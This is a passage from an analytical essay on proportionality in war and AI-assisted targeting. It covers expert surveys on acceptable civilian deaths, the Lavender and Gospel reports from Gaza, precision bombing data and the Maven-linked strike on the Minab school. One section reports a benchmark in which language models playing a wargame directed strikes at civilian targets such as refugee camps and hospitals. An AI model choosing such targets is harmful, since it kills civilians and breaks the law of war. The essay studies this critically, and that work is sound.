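A strike can fall below the cut-off and still be unlawful. Three expected deaths might be acceptable for an enemy headquarters and excessive for a single lookout. A calculation therefore needs some rate of exchange between deaths and military advantage. In its simplest form:

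**permitted civilian deaths = k × military value**

Suppose planners give a radio mast a military value of 4 and a headquarters a value of 40, and *k* is the number of expected civilian deaths allowed per unit of value. If *k* is 0.5, the limits are two deaths at the mast and 20 at the headquarters. If *k* is 3, they are 12 and 120. Better surveillance would improve the estimate of who is there, and counting the dead afterwards would test the casualty model, but neither would show whether *k* should be 0.5 or 3.

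The military value of destroying a radio mast is partly a matter of fact, since an army can find out later whether the attack silenced the enemy's radios. But someone still has to decide how much silencing them was worth.

Vestner describes a computational model that does this arithmetic. It gives numerical weights to civilian lives, injuries and property, and to military gains such as captured ground, disrupted enemy activity and lower enemy morale, and it includes probabilities. He expects armies that use AI for these assessments to quantify "excessive" in some way. He may well be right, but programmers would have to choose the weights, as the designers of Arkin's governor did when they made up its table of military necessity. A program could instead infer *k* from strikes that commanders approved in the past, but it would then reproduce their judgements, including any unlawful ones.

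### How far experts disagree

De Wijze, Statman and colleagues (2020), in *Unreliable Protection*, tested whether experts agree on how many civilian deaths a given military advantage can justify. They questioned 289 academics in 11 countries who worked on the law or ethics of war, 234 American and Israeli officers, and 960 members of the American public. Everyone read about two planned attacks, one on the enemy's main headquarters and the other on a fairly small airbase.

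Respondents who thought the target was legitimate could say that the attack was permissible only if it posed no risk to civilians, or with almost any number of civilian deaths, or up to a number they specified. They could also decline to answer. The researchers varied the order of the targets, whether respondents first saw an irrelevant number, and whether the attack was still to come or already over.

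The experts understood the rule. According to the summary in the Israel Democracy Institute's *Proportionality in Public Policy* (2019), they chose the two extreme answers less often than the public did. They also consistently allowed more deaths for the headquarters than for the airbase, which the public did not. But their numbers were far apart:

| Attack on the headquarters | Academics | Officers |
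|---|---|---|
| Median number of deaths allowed | 125 | 50 |
| Gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles | 450 | 183 |

Relative to the numbers they gave, the two groups disagreed about equally. The officers' gap is much smaller in absolute terms, but it is about 3.7 times their median, and the academics' gap is about 3.6 times theirs. If an attack on the headquarters were expected to kill 150 civilians, at least a quarter of the officers who gave a number would have allowed it and at least half would have forbidden it.

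American academics and officers were more permissive than their foreign counterparts and agreed less with one another. Details such as order and irrelevant numbers swayed the academics as much as they swayed the public, but had no significant effect on the officers.

Political views may also affect judgments of proportionality. *Facts, Preferences and Doctrine* reports a related experiment on targeted killings with 331 legal experts, in which 90.9% of the hawks judged the plan proportionate, against 52.1% of the doves. Both groups still adjusted their answers when the facts changed.

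Some critics say such surveys take the decision out of its setting. In Just Security, the lawyers Blank, Corn and Jensen objected to an earlier survey because the legal test is what a reasonable commander expected beforehand, given everything she knew. The survey's author agreed in a reply there that context often matters in real decisions. A real commander would have maps, intelligence and a legal adviser, which might bring the answers closer together. Still, every participant in Statman's experiment read the same two descriptions, so differences in information can't explain the spread in their answers.

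This result is a problem for training a machine on expert judgement, because the experts disagree. Software trained on American officers' judgements would probably permit more deaths than software trained on Israeli officers' judgements, and nobody could show from the data which was correct.

The officers disagreed widely about how many deaths were acceptable. This weakens the case for relying on a reasonable commander's judgement, which critics of autonomous weapons often contrast with a machine's fixed rule, at least as much as it weakens the case for the rule. A machine would at least apply its rule consistently. If a government capped deaths at the officers' median of 50, it would restrain the half who would accept more. But the stricter half might come to treat 50 as acceptable, and a badly chosen cap would affect every strike.

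The researchers drew different lessons from the disagreement. One of them, Raanan Sulitzeanu-Kenan, said in the Israel Democracy Institute's *Study Reveals* that they had hoped experts would supply the "coefficient" relating military value to permitted deaths, "but they couldn't". In the same article, the lawyer Amichai Cohen proposed judging the care taken before an attack and the investigation afterwards. A later paper, *In Bello Proportionality*, turns to virtue ethics, which focuses on the character of the person deciding. Software could record whether a commander had followed Cohen's steps, but it is harder to see what virtue would mean for the software itself.

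### Language models choose targets

Drinkall's benchmark, in which language models sometimes chose civilian targets, also measured how much civilian harm they would accept. In each simulation, one model played all six countries in a crisis in the South China Sea, Eastern Europe or the Middle East. On each of 14 turns, every country chose up to three actions from a list of 30, which ran from diplomacy to air strikes.

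Drinkall gave each civilian or dual-use target a casualty value, the average from three real attacks in the past ten years. A bridge counted as 5 deaths, a railway station as 30, a refugee camp as 86 and a hospital as 210.

| Model | Strikes on civilian targets per simulation | Strikes on dual-use targets per simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 3.47 | 17.43 |
| GPT-4o | 1.50 | 16.83 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 0.90 | 14.77 |

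In a simulation with 252 possible actions, even Llama directed less than 2% of them at civilian targets. That is still far too many, since an attack directed at a refugee camp is unlawful however few people it kills. The average casualty value of the chosen strikes rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five, and it rose for all three models. A commander who tested a model only on the opening of a crisis would get too favourable a picture.

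The benchmark's casualty figures are limited evidence about proportionality. The benchmark put no value on military advantage, so it couldn't show whether the harm from a strike on a bridge was excessive. The average also mixes lawful attacks with plainly unlawful ones, and a strike on one hospital adds as much to the total as strikes on 42 bridges. Half of the listed actions were strikes, which may have encouraged the models to attack. No human officers played the same game for comparison.

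These models are also much less capable than those of late 2026. In the newer WARBENCH tests, compliance with the law varied greatly between models. A better model could read intelligence more carefully and estimate casualties more accurately, but it would still have no exchange rate between civilian harm and military advantage.

### The reports from Gaza

In Statman's experiment, Israeli officers tolerated fewer civilian deaths than American officers did. Reports from the war in Gaza describe a much more permissive practice from October 2023. The Lieber Institute's *AI-Based Targeting in Gaza* (2024) discusses two decision-support systems that the Israeli army reportedly used there. Gospel identifies buildings and other objects, and Lavender identifies people. Israeli experts said the army applied them only at the "very preliminary stages" of creating and authorising a target.

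The journalist Yuval Abraham gave a different account in +972 Magazine and Local Call in April 2024, based on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They said that Lavender had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and that about 10% of the identifications checked in a sample were wrong. Some officers spent about 20 seconds on a target before approving it. According to these sources, the army had previously permitted no civilian deaths in a strike on a junior militant, but early in the war it permitted 15 or 20, and sometimes more than 100 in a strike on a senior commander. The New York Times reported in December 2024 that an order of 7 October 2023 had let mid-ranking officers risk up to 20 civilians in a strike.

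The Israeli army denied using an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone was a militant. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts examined each target independently. It also said it assessed proportionality for each strike and did not attack when the expected harm was excessive. It acknowledged to The New York Times that its rules of engagement had changed after 7 October, but said they remained lawful.

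A database can also produce a list of suspects, so the dispute over whether Lavender is one matters less than it seems. Records of how often analysts rejected Lavender's suggestions would be better evidence of what the checks achieved.

If the 10% error rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake. Misidentification also changes the proportionality calculation. If ten strikes on supposed junior militants each killed the target and 15 civilians, and one of the ten targets was misidentified, the dead would be nine militants and 151 civilians. The strike on the wrong man would bring no military advantage, so no value of *k* could justify its 16 deaths.

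Abraham's sources also said that software estimated how many people were in a house by taking the number who lived there before the war and reducing it by the share of the neighbourhood that had left. If half had gone, a house of ten counted as five. The army would be using a neighbourhood average to decide about one house, which might hold nobody, because families often leave together, or 20 people, because those who stay may take in relatives.

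### A record for reviewers or a permission to kill

Explicit numbers can help people outside the chain of command review a strike. Nasu, in *The Rule of Law in Armed Conflict*, describes a growing gap between what commanders consider lawful when they attack and how outside reviewers judge them afterwards. A record made before the strike would narrow that gap by showing what the commander expected. Without one, reviewers may have little evidence except the number of dead, which doesn't settle whether the attack was lawful.

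Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch told Defense Daily that cut-off values forced commanders to discuss what harm was acceptable. Chris Woods, who ran the monitoring group Airwars, said that civilian harm fell when commanders received a clear limit of one or five. David Deptula, a retired Air Force general, argued that a limit of zero went well beyond what the law requires and gave ISIS more time to commit atrocities by slowing the campaign.

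These benefits depend on someone checking the estimates. Garlasco said that the Pentagon had stopped investigating on the ground in 2015 and never compared expected deaths with actual ones. A Pentagon spokesman answered that statistics on a single estimation tool were generally impractical because so many things affect civilian casualties. Larry Lewis, who had studied civilian casualties for the Joint Staff, strongly disagreed. An army mainly needs to count deaths to find out whether strikes with an estimate of three kill three people on average. The spokesman's objection would have some force if the aim were to credit one program with saving lives. Defense Daily reports that the correction could raise or lower the estimates, since estimates that are too high stop strikes that would have been lawful.

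Critics fear that the numbers make killing routine. JURIST's *Gaza Exposes the Limits and Dangers of IHL’s Proportionality Rule* (2025) observes that the rule itself lets planners factor civilian deaths into an attack as "collateral damage". A cut-off value makes this easier, because a commander whose estimate is below it may feel that the question is closed. Gersten's story about Mullah Omar suggests that some officers wanted the numbers so that they could treat the question as closed. But removing the numbers doesn't prevent the deaths, and it leaves a reviewer with less evidence. The stronger case is for keeping the estimate, checking it against results, and treating a low figure only as a reason to go on to the legal judgement.

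A limit on the expected civilian deaths from each strike does not limit the total. If software proposed 100 strikes with three expected deaths each, every strike would pass a cut-off of five, and together they would be expected to kill 300 civilians. Human planners can do the same, but more slowly. An army that lets machines propose or carry out attacks at machine speed would also need a limit on the number of strikes, or on total expected deaths, after which a person must review the whole campaign.

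## Has greater precision reduced civilian harm?

Whether greater precision spares civilians depends partly on how many strikes an army makes with it. In the simplest account:

**civilian deaths = number of strikes × average civilian deaths per strike**

More precise weapons can increase total civilian deaths if they also lead to more strikes. Suppose an air force makes 100 strikes that kill an average of two civilians each, for a total of 200. If better weapons cut that average by 60%, to 0.8, but also let it make 400 strikes, it kills 320 civilians, 60% more than before. With four times as many strikes, the average would have to fall below 0.5 before fewer civilians died.

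The higher total doesn't prove that the new weapons increased civilian harm. The extra strikes might have shortened the war, or replaced shelling that would have killed more people. A casualty count alone can't show whether precision spared anyone, because we would also need to know what the army would have done without the new weapons.

### Four causes of civilian deaths

Better hit accuracy affects some causes of civilian deaths and not others:

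| Cause of death | Effect of better hit accuracy |
|---|---|
| The weapon misses its aim point | Fewer deaths |
| The attacker misidentifies the target | No help, and possibly more deaths, since fewer weapons miss |
| Civilians the attacker hasn't seen are inside or near a lawful target | Fewer deaths next door if the army switches to a smaller warhead, but little help for people inside |
| The attacker means to kill civilians | More deaths |

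Attackers also kill civilians they have seen, accepting those deaths as proportionate. A smaller warhead can spare some of these people too.

If misses caused ten of every 100 civilian deaths in a campaign, perfect steering with the same warheads would prevent those ten but not the other 90.

### What guidance achieves

The best case for precision compares guided bombs with unguided ones. Suppose a bomb must land within 10 metres of a radio mast to destroy it. If the bombs scatter around the aim point in the usual bell-shaped pattern, and half of them land within *c* metres of it, then:

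**chance of a hit = 1 − 0.5^((10/c)²)**

An unguided bomb with a *c* of 100 metres has about a 0.7% chance of destroying the mast, so the air force would need roughly 330 of them for a 90% chance. A single guided bomb with a *c* of 5 metres has a 94% chance. If the mast stands in a town, nearly all of the 330 unguided bombs will fall on something else. If the air force would otherwise have dropped them, using the guided bomb spares a great many people.

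But sometimes the alternative to a guided attack is no attack. Suppose a commander's cut-off is five expected civilian deaths. She would refuse an unguided attack that she expected to kill 12 civilians, but might approve a guided one that she expected to kill three. If she approves it, precision has raised the expected civilian deaths from zero to three. The strike may still be lawful and worth making, because it lets the army destroy the target.

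### Drones and jets over Afghanistan

Drones and fighter jets in Afghanistan both carried guided weapons, so comparing them gives some idea of how much civilian harm depends on factors other than guidance. Larry Lewis, then at the Center for Naval Analyses, a research organisation closely linked to the American armed forces, compared them over the year from mid-2010 to mid-2011. According to The Guardian's *US drone strikes more deadly to Afghan civilians than manned aircraft* (2013), he had access to classified records of the strikes and of the civilians they killed or injured.

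Press reports garbled the result. One that Geographical Imaginations' *Drones and civilian casualties in Afghanistan* (2013) quotes said drones caused ten times more civilian casualties than crewed aircraft. Lewis's own summary, which Geographical Imaginations' *Playing a blinder* reproduces, is about rates. Drone strikes were roughly ten times more likely than crewed aircraft to cause civilian casualties "per engagement", but caused about as many per incident, which seems to mean per engagement that hurt civilians.

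*Under Afghan Skies (1)*, on the same blog, counts 294 drone strikes out of 5,409 in 2011, or just 5.4%. If each was ten times as likely as a crewed strike to hurt civilians, drones would have caused a little over a third of the civilian casualties from the air, and crewed aircraft would have caused the rest. This estimate is rough because the year Lewis studied began in the middle of 2010.

The finding counts against Arkin's argument that a robot can wait before firing because it has no need to protect itself. Drone crews could also wait without risking their lives, yet they did worse than pilots in the air. This doesn't prove that using drones caused the difference. Commanders may have given drones harder targets, such as individuals in villages, and jets may more often have bombed where soldiers on the ground could describe the scene. The crews may also have had different training. Drones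 routinely watched targets for crewed aircraft, so their cameras may explain part of the jets' better record.

Lewis's year came after General Stanley McChrystal, who had commanded the forces in Afghanistan, announced measures to reduce civilian casualties from air operations. In his best-known order, he told commanders to limit air strikes on houses. *The Human Factor* (2022) describes the policies and tactics of that period as effective at reducing civilian harm, and they didn't depend on more accurate bombs. A commander can reduce the number of strikes by deciding not to bomb a house, and may reduce the deaths per strike by watching a house for a day before bombing it.

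American officials have warned that such restraint is neither legally required nor practical in larger wars. They are partly right. A patrol under fire from a farmhouse can often withdraw, while a brigade facing an armoured column may not be able to. But *The Human Factor* argues that this view overstates how impractical it is to protect civilians, and that the battles for Mosul and Raqqa showed the consequences of commanders removing the safeguards.

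### Accurate strikes on the wrong people

President Obama called the American campaign against ISIS in Iraq and Syria "the most precise air campaign in history" in a speech replayed by Democracy Now! (2021). The Pentagon's own files are less flattering. *Hidden Pentagon Records Reveal Patterns of Failure in Deadly Airstrikes* (Khan, 2021) draws on the military's confidential assessments of more than 1,300 reports of civilian casualties since 2014, obtained by The New York Times. Khan also spent years visiting bomb sites.

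The text that The Press Democrat reprinted includes two cases of misidentification. In one, American forces mistook a family's car for a car bomb. The strike killed Majid Mahmoud Ahmed, his wife and their two children, who were fleeing the fighting in the car, and three other civilians. In the other, in Ramadi in November 2015, observers saw a man drag an "unknown heavy object" into an ISIS fighting position. A review after the strike on the building found that the object was a child.

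A better-aimed bomb would not have saved the family or the child. Intimacies of Remote Warfare, a Dutch research project, reports that Khan blamed most of the failures on flawed intelligence, confirmation bias and misidentified targets. Confirmation bias is much the same as the "scenario fulfillment" that General Crist suspected aboard the Vincennes.

The files cover only strikes that somebody had reported for hurting civilians, so they can't show how often strikes hurt civilians overall. In an earlier investigation, Khan and a sociologist examined 103 strikes in one area of northern Iraq and interviewed witnesses and officers. One strike in five had killed a civilian, according to GIJN, a network of investigative journalists. Khan said this was 31 times the rate the Pentagon claimed.

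That implies an official rate of about one strike in 155 that killed civilians, or six or seven in every 1,000. Khan's rate implies about 200 in every 1,000. Her sample came from a single area and may not represent the whole campaign, but sampling alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap. An air force that doesn't visit the places it has bombed will miss many of the civilians it has killed, and may sincerely believe that its weapons kill few of them.

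### Families in the basement

The battle for Raqqa, the Syrian city that ISIS called its capital, shows how air strikes can kill civilians when attackers don't know who is inside a building. Amnesty International and the monitoring group Airwars estimated that the American-led coalition killed 1,600 civilians there in 2017. They had gathered 1,000 names and verified 641 deaths on the ground, according to *Military's Bloody Battle for Raqqa Seen as ‘Cautionary Tale’* (2022). One air strike killed at least 32 people, 20 of them children, when it destroyed a five-storey building where families were sheltering in the basement. A week later, another strike killed 27 civilians in a nearby building, many of them relatives of the first victims.

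The Pentagon asked the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, to find out what had gone wrong. For RAND's 2022 report, *Understanding Civilian Harm in Raqqa and Its Implications for Future Conflicts*, researchers interviewed more than 80 people, including commanders, pilots, aid workers and journalists. According to *Civilian Casualties*, by Raqqa is Being Slaughtered Silently, they also read thousands of pages of military records, including strike logs and casualty assessments.

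Military Times' *Pentagon policies don't do enough to prevent harm to civilians* (2022) reports that RAND named conditions on the ground and a lack of good intelligence as the main causes of civilian casualties. RAND didn't accuse the coalition of breaking the law, and found that the Pentagon had followed its own policies, which go beyond what the law requires. The coalition still killed a great many civilians, even though it took its rules seriously and had excellent weapons.

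RAND also criticised two larger decisions, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and allies didn't do enough to lessen civilian casualties*. The coalition encircled the city, which probably increased civilian harm. It also relied on air power to keep its own soldiers out of the fighting. This shifted risk from the soldiers to civilians, which is the opposite of what the principle of double intention requires.

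The study estimated that 60–80% of Raqqa was destroyed, according to CBS News' *Battle for Raqqa offers "cautionary tale" on harm to civilians*. American artillery also shelled the city, so guided bombs did not cause all of this damage. Unguided bombing on the same scale would surely have killed more people. But even an air force that hit every building it aimed at could have destroyed most of the city by targeting enough buildings.

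### Pilots who can see their targets

In Ukraine, the pilot of a short-range drone usually watches live video until the drone strikes or drops its explosive. The weapon is accurate and cheap, and its charge is small. If misses and poor visibility caused most civilian deaths, we would expect such a weapon to spare civilians.

United Nations monitors counted at least 395 civilians killed and 2,635 injured by short-range drones between February 2022 and April 2025, according to UN News' *Short-range drone attacks deepen crisis on Ukrainian frontlines* (2025). That is about ten deaths a month, and recent months have been far worse. The figures below are the monitors' data, as reported in Ukrinform's *In January, drones cause more civilian casualties in Ukraine* (2025), The Kyiv Independent and Frontliner's *The drone sees its target*.

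| Month | Civilians killed by short-range drones | Civilians killed by all weapons | Drones' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 38 | 139 | 27% |
| March 2026 | 66 | 211 | 31% |
| July 2026 | 111 | 437 | 25% |

Deaths from short-range drones nearly tripled between January 2025 and July 2026, but their share of all deaths hardly changed because other weapons were killing more people too. Long-range missiles and drones caused 45% of all casualties in May 2026, according to UN News (2026). Short-range drones injured 710 people in July, when monitors recorded more casualties from these weapons than in any previous month.

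Part of the reason is that some drone operators were trying to kill civilians. The Kyiv Independent's *Russia's short-range drone strikes cause over 3,000 civilian casualties in Ukraine* reports that the monitors documented attacks in which operators deliberately targeted people driving private cars, cycling, walking or evacuating. The camera and steering helped these operators attack civilians illegally, and software that keeps a drone on target through jamming would help them too.

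The published totals don't separate deliberate attacks from mistakes. Soldiers near the front also use ordinary cars and motorcycles, and a drone pilot with a poor image may mistake a farmer for a soldier. The totals also don't include the number of drone flights. Deaths nearly tripled between the first and last months in the table, but if the number of flights more than tripled, the average flight killed fewer civilians. Drones have also replaced some artillery, so part of the increase may be offset by fewer deaths from shelling. None of these factors would account for the attacks on cyclists.

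### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, missiles struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern city of Minab. A fact-finding mission appointed by the UN Human Rights Council reported that an American air strike with two cruise missiles killed 157 people there, including 123 children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Iranian state media have given higher figures.

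The mission found that the school building was the intended point of impact. It ruled out both a stray missile and incidental damage from an attack on the Revolutionary Guard compound next door, as the Associated Press reported in Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. Because the school was the intended point of impact, a less accurate missile might have missed it and left the children alive.

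The mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed war crimes in two strikes that day. The White House rejected the report. The American government hasn't directly accepted responsibility for Minab, although Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads US Central Command, testified that the incident "correlated" with an American attack. Just Security points out that the fragments matched Tomahawk cruise missiles, which only the United States was known to be using in the conflict.

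In the other strike, according to the mission, Precision Strike Missiles scattered tungsten pellets over a sports complex and a residential area in Lamerd and killed 22 civilians. Central Command denies responsibility. A missile that bursts exactly where its crew intended can still spread pellets over a wide area, so precision alone does not ensure that nearby civilians are safe.

*AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that, according to senior American officials, the military used the Maven Smart System, a decision-support system that grew out of Project Maven, to identify priority targets in Iran and help choose the weapons. That use is well established, but most other information about AI's role comes from unnamed officials because the Pentagon has not published its inquiry into Minab.

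Bloomberg's sources, whom EconoTimes summarises, said that military records still listed the school site as a Revolutionary Guard facility and that Maven then recommended it for attack on the first day. They also said that some staff at Central Command trusted Maven's recommendations too much. 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese summary of American press reports, adds that satellite pictures from 2018 already showed brightly painted walls and a football pitch. An American analyst noticed the change in 2019 but recorded it in a system that was not linked to the main military database. Some staff had expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent information. Palantir, which makes Maven, said it was not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting flaws in the intelligence.

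Other officials saw less of a role for AI. In March, some told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the mistake and that it looked like a common human error. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reported a similar view from its own sources. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), CNN's sources said the military's target-development platform carried warnings to recheck old intelligence, and that officers ignored them for "expediency".

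In one account, staff relied on a program to warn them and it didn't, while in the other they failed to act on a program's warning. Both could be true if the warnings appeared in a different system from the one staff were relying on, or if a general warning about old data covered so many targets that nobody stopped to consider this one. The inquiry should settle this if it is ever published.

Despite the argument about blame, no account has Maven ordering or carrying out the attack, and the outdated record was a human failure that was already years old. It is still unknown whether AI made anyone less likely to catch the error. Bloomberg's sources said that Maven had cut work on target lists from hours to minutes, which left less time to ask what the building was now used for. But the military had also weakened its human checks. Civilian-harm specialists did not assess the site before the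 strike, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had drastically cut the Pentagon office that Congress created to prevent such mistakes, according to Michigan Public (2026). Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) treated the use of outdated intelligence as a failure to take all feasible precautions.

Civilian harm also depends on the number of strikes. The United States and Israel struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 within a month, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). Even if the records were wrong about only one target in 1,000, 13 attacks in that month would have hit the wrong place. A system that doubled the number of targets would have to halve the error rate to keep the number of wrong attacks the same.

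### Software that looks for civilians

Lewis, who later founded a centre for autonomy and AI at the Center for Naval Analyses, thinks software could prevent some of these deaths. He told O'Connor that civilian casualties "often came from false assumptions that go unchallenged", and that AI which merely copies existing military tasks can speed up that kind of error. Armies rarely ask for features that prevent civilian harm, he said, so they don't get them. He also wants someone to check the results of operations that use AI, because otherwise nobody can tell whether the tools are helping.

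After Minab, Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to Maven, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which summarises Bloomberg's reporting. The software can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is in military or civilian use. It still can't correct the official database. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* describes a simpler idea from targeting experts, which is to compare targets automatically with public services such as Google Maps and send anything odd to a person.

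This use of AI can tolerate much more error than automatic targeting can. Suppose that 130 of 13,000 planned targets have become civilian since the last review. A program catches 80% of them, or 104, and wrongly flags 5% of the other 12,870, or about 644. Analysts then have to recheck 748 targets. At half an hour each, that takes 374 hours of work, which 40 analysts could finish in a little over nine hours. Most of the flags are false, as they were for the drone in the market town, but a false flag here takes up half an hour of an analyst's time, while one from the drone could get someone killed.

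The program would still miss 26 civilian sites, some of which would not be on any public map. It would also fail if officers clicked through the warnings to save time, as CNN's sources said they had before Minab. Even so, this may be the most useful thing AI could do for civilians in the near future, and it doesn't require a weapon that picks its own targets.

### When no pilot is involved

People chose the targets in all of these cases, so they provide only indirect evidence about autonomous weapons. Some of the same mistakes can still happen, however. An army that sends an autonomous weapon to destroy a building without knowing that families are in the basement will kill them, just as it would with a guided bomb. A commander who relies on old records to decide that an area holds only military vehicles can make the same mistake as at Minab before launching the weapon.

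The evidence about misidentification applies less directly to machines, because they make different mistakes. Where a person might mistake a child for a heavy object because they expected to find fighters, software might do so because the two had the same outline, and repeat the error wherever that outline appeared. Khan's files are good evidence that human attackers set a low standard, but they can't show whether a machine would beat it.

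Deliberate attacks are harder to judge. If the Russian pilots who hunted cyclists were acting on their own, replacing them with software that attacked only armoured vehicles would save lives, and Arkin would be right about the value of removing human malice. But if their commanders ordered or tolerated the attacks, those commanders could give the weapon a target profile that included civilian cars, and there would be no pilot who could refuse the order.

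In Raqqa, the coalition relied on air power partly so that it could put fewer of its own soldiers on the ground. Autonomous weapons would let a government send even fewer, which would protect soldiers but could put civilians at greater risk. Soldiers on the ground can sometimes find out who is in a basement, and a state that risks fewer of its own people may be more willing to fight in a city.

Autonomy could also change the number of strikes more than guidance did. An army with 100 drone pilots who can each fly ten missions a day can make at most 1,000 attacks a day. If the drones choose their own targets, the limit becomes the number of drones the army can build and launch. If that raised the total to 5,000 attacks a day, the average attack would have to kill no more than a fifth as many civilians as before to keep daily deaths from rising. Wood's indoor drone might meet that standard if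 it replaced his bomb in the same attack, but it would be much less likely to if the army used the drones to attack thousands of places it would never have bombed.
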